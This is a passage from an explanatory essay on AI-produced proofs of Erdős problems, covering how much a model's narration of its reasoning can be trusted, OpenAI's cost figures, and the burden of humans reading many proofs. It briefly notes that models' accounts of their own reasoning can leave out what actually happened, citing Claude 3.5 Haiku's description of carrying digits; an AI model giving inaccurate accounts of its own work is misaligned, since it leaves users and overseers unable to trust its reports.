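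This narration is weak evidence of how the model found the proofs. Willison (2026) notes that the model reconstructed the story from reasoning that OpenAI has not published, so outsiders can't compare the two. Even the original reasoning might leave out much of what happened inside the network, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying digits did. Willison also notes that OpenAI said each solution cost less than $2,000 but did not say how many other problems it spent that much on without solving them.

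Experts have praised some of the ideas in AI proofs. The Washington Post, which has a content partnership with OpenAI, quotes the Princeton mathematician Noga Alon calling a model's answer to another old Erdős problem a "spectacular solution". But somebody has to read a proof to judge it, and if proofs really cost less than $2,000 each, models could soon produce more than people can read.

If a model produced 500 proofs and one mathematician needed a week to digest each, the whole set would take nearly ten years. Carter worries that discoveries will be lost because there is more output than people can read. In mathematics, this is probably a more immediate danger than proofs that nobody could ever follow. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Akshay Venkatesh, a Fields Medallist like Tao, warns that mathematicians could lose their direct experience of understanding.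 A Lean check on problem 1196 would have confirmed that the conjecture was true, but mathematicians had to study the proof to get a method they could use on other problems.
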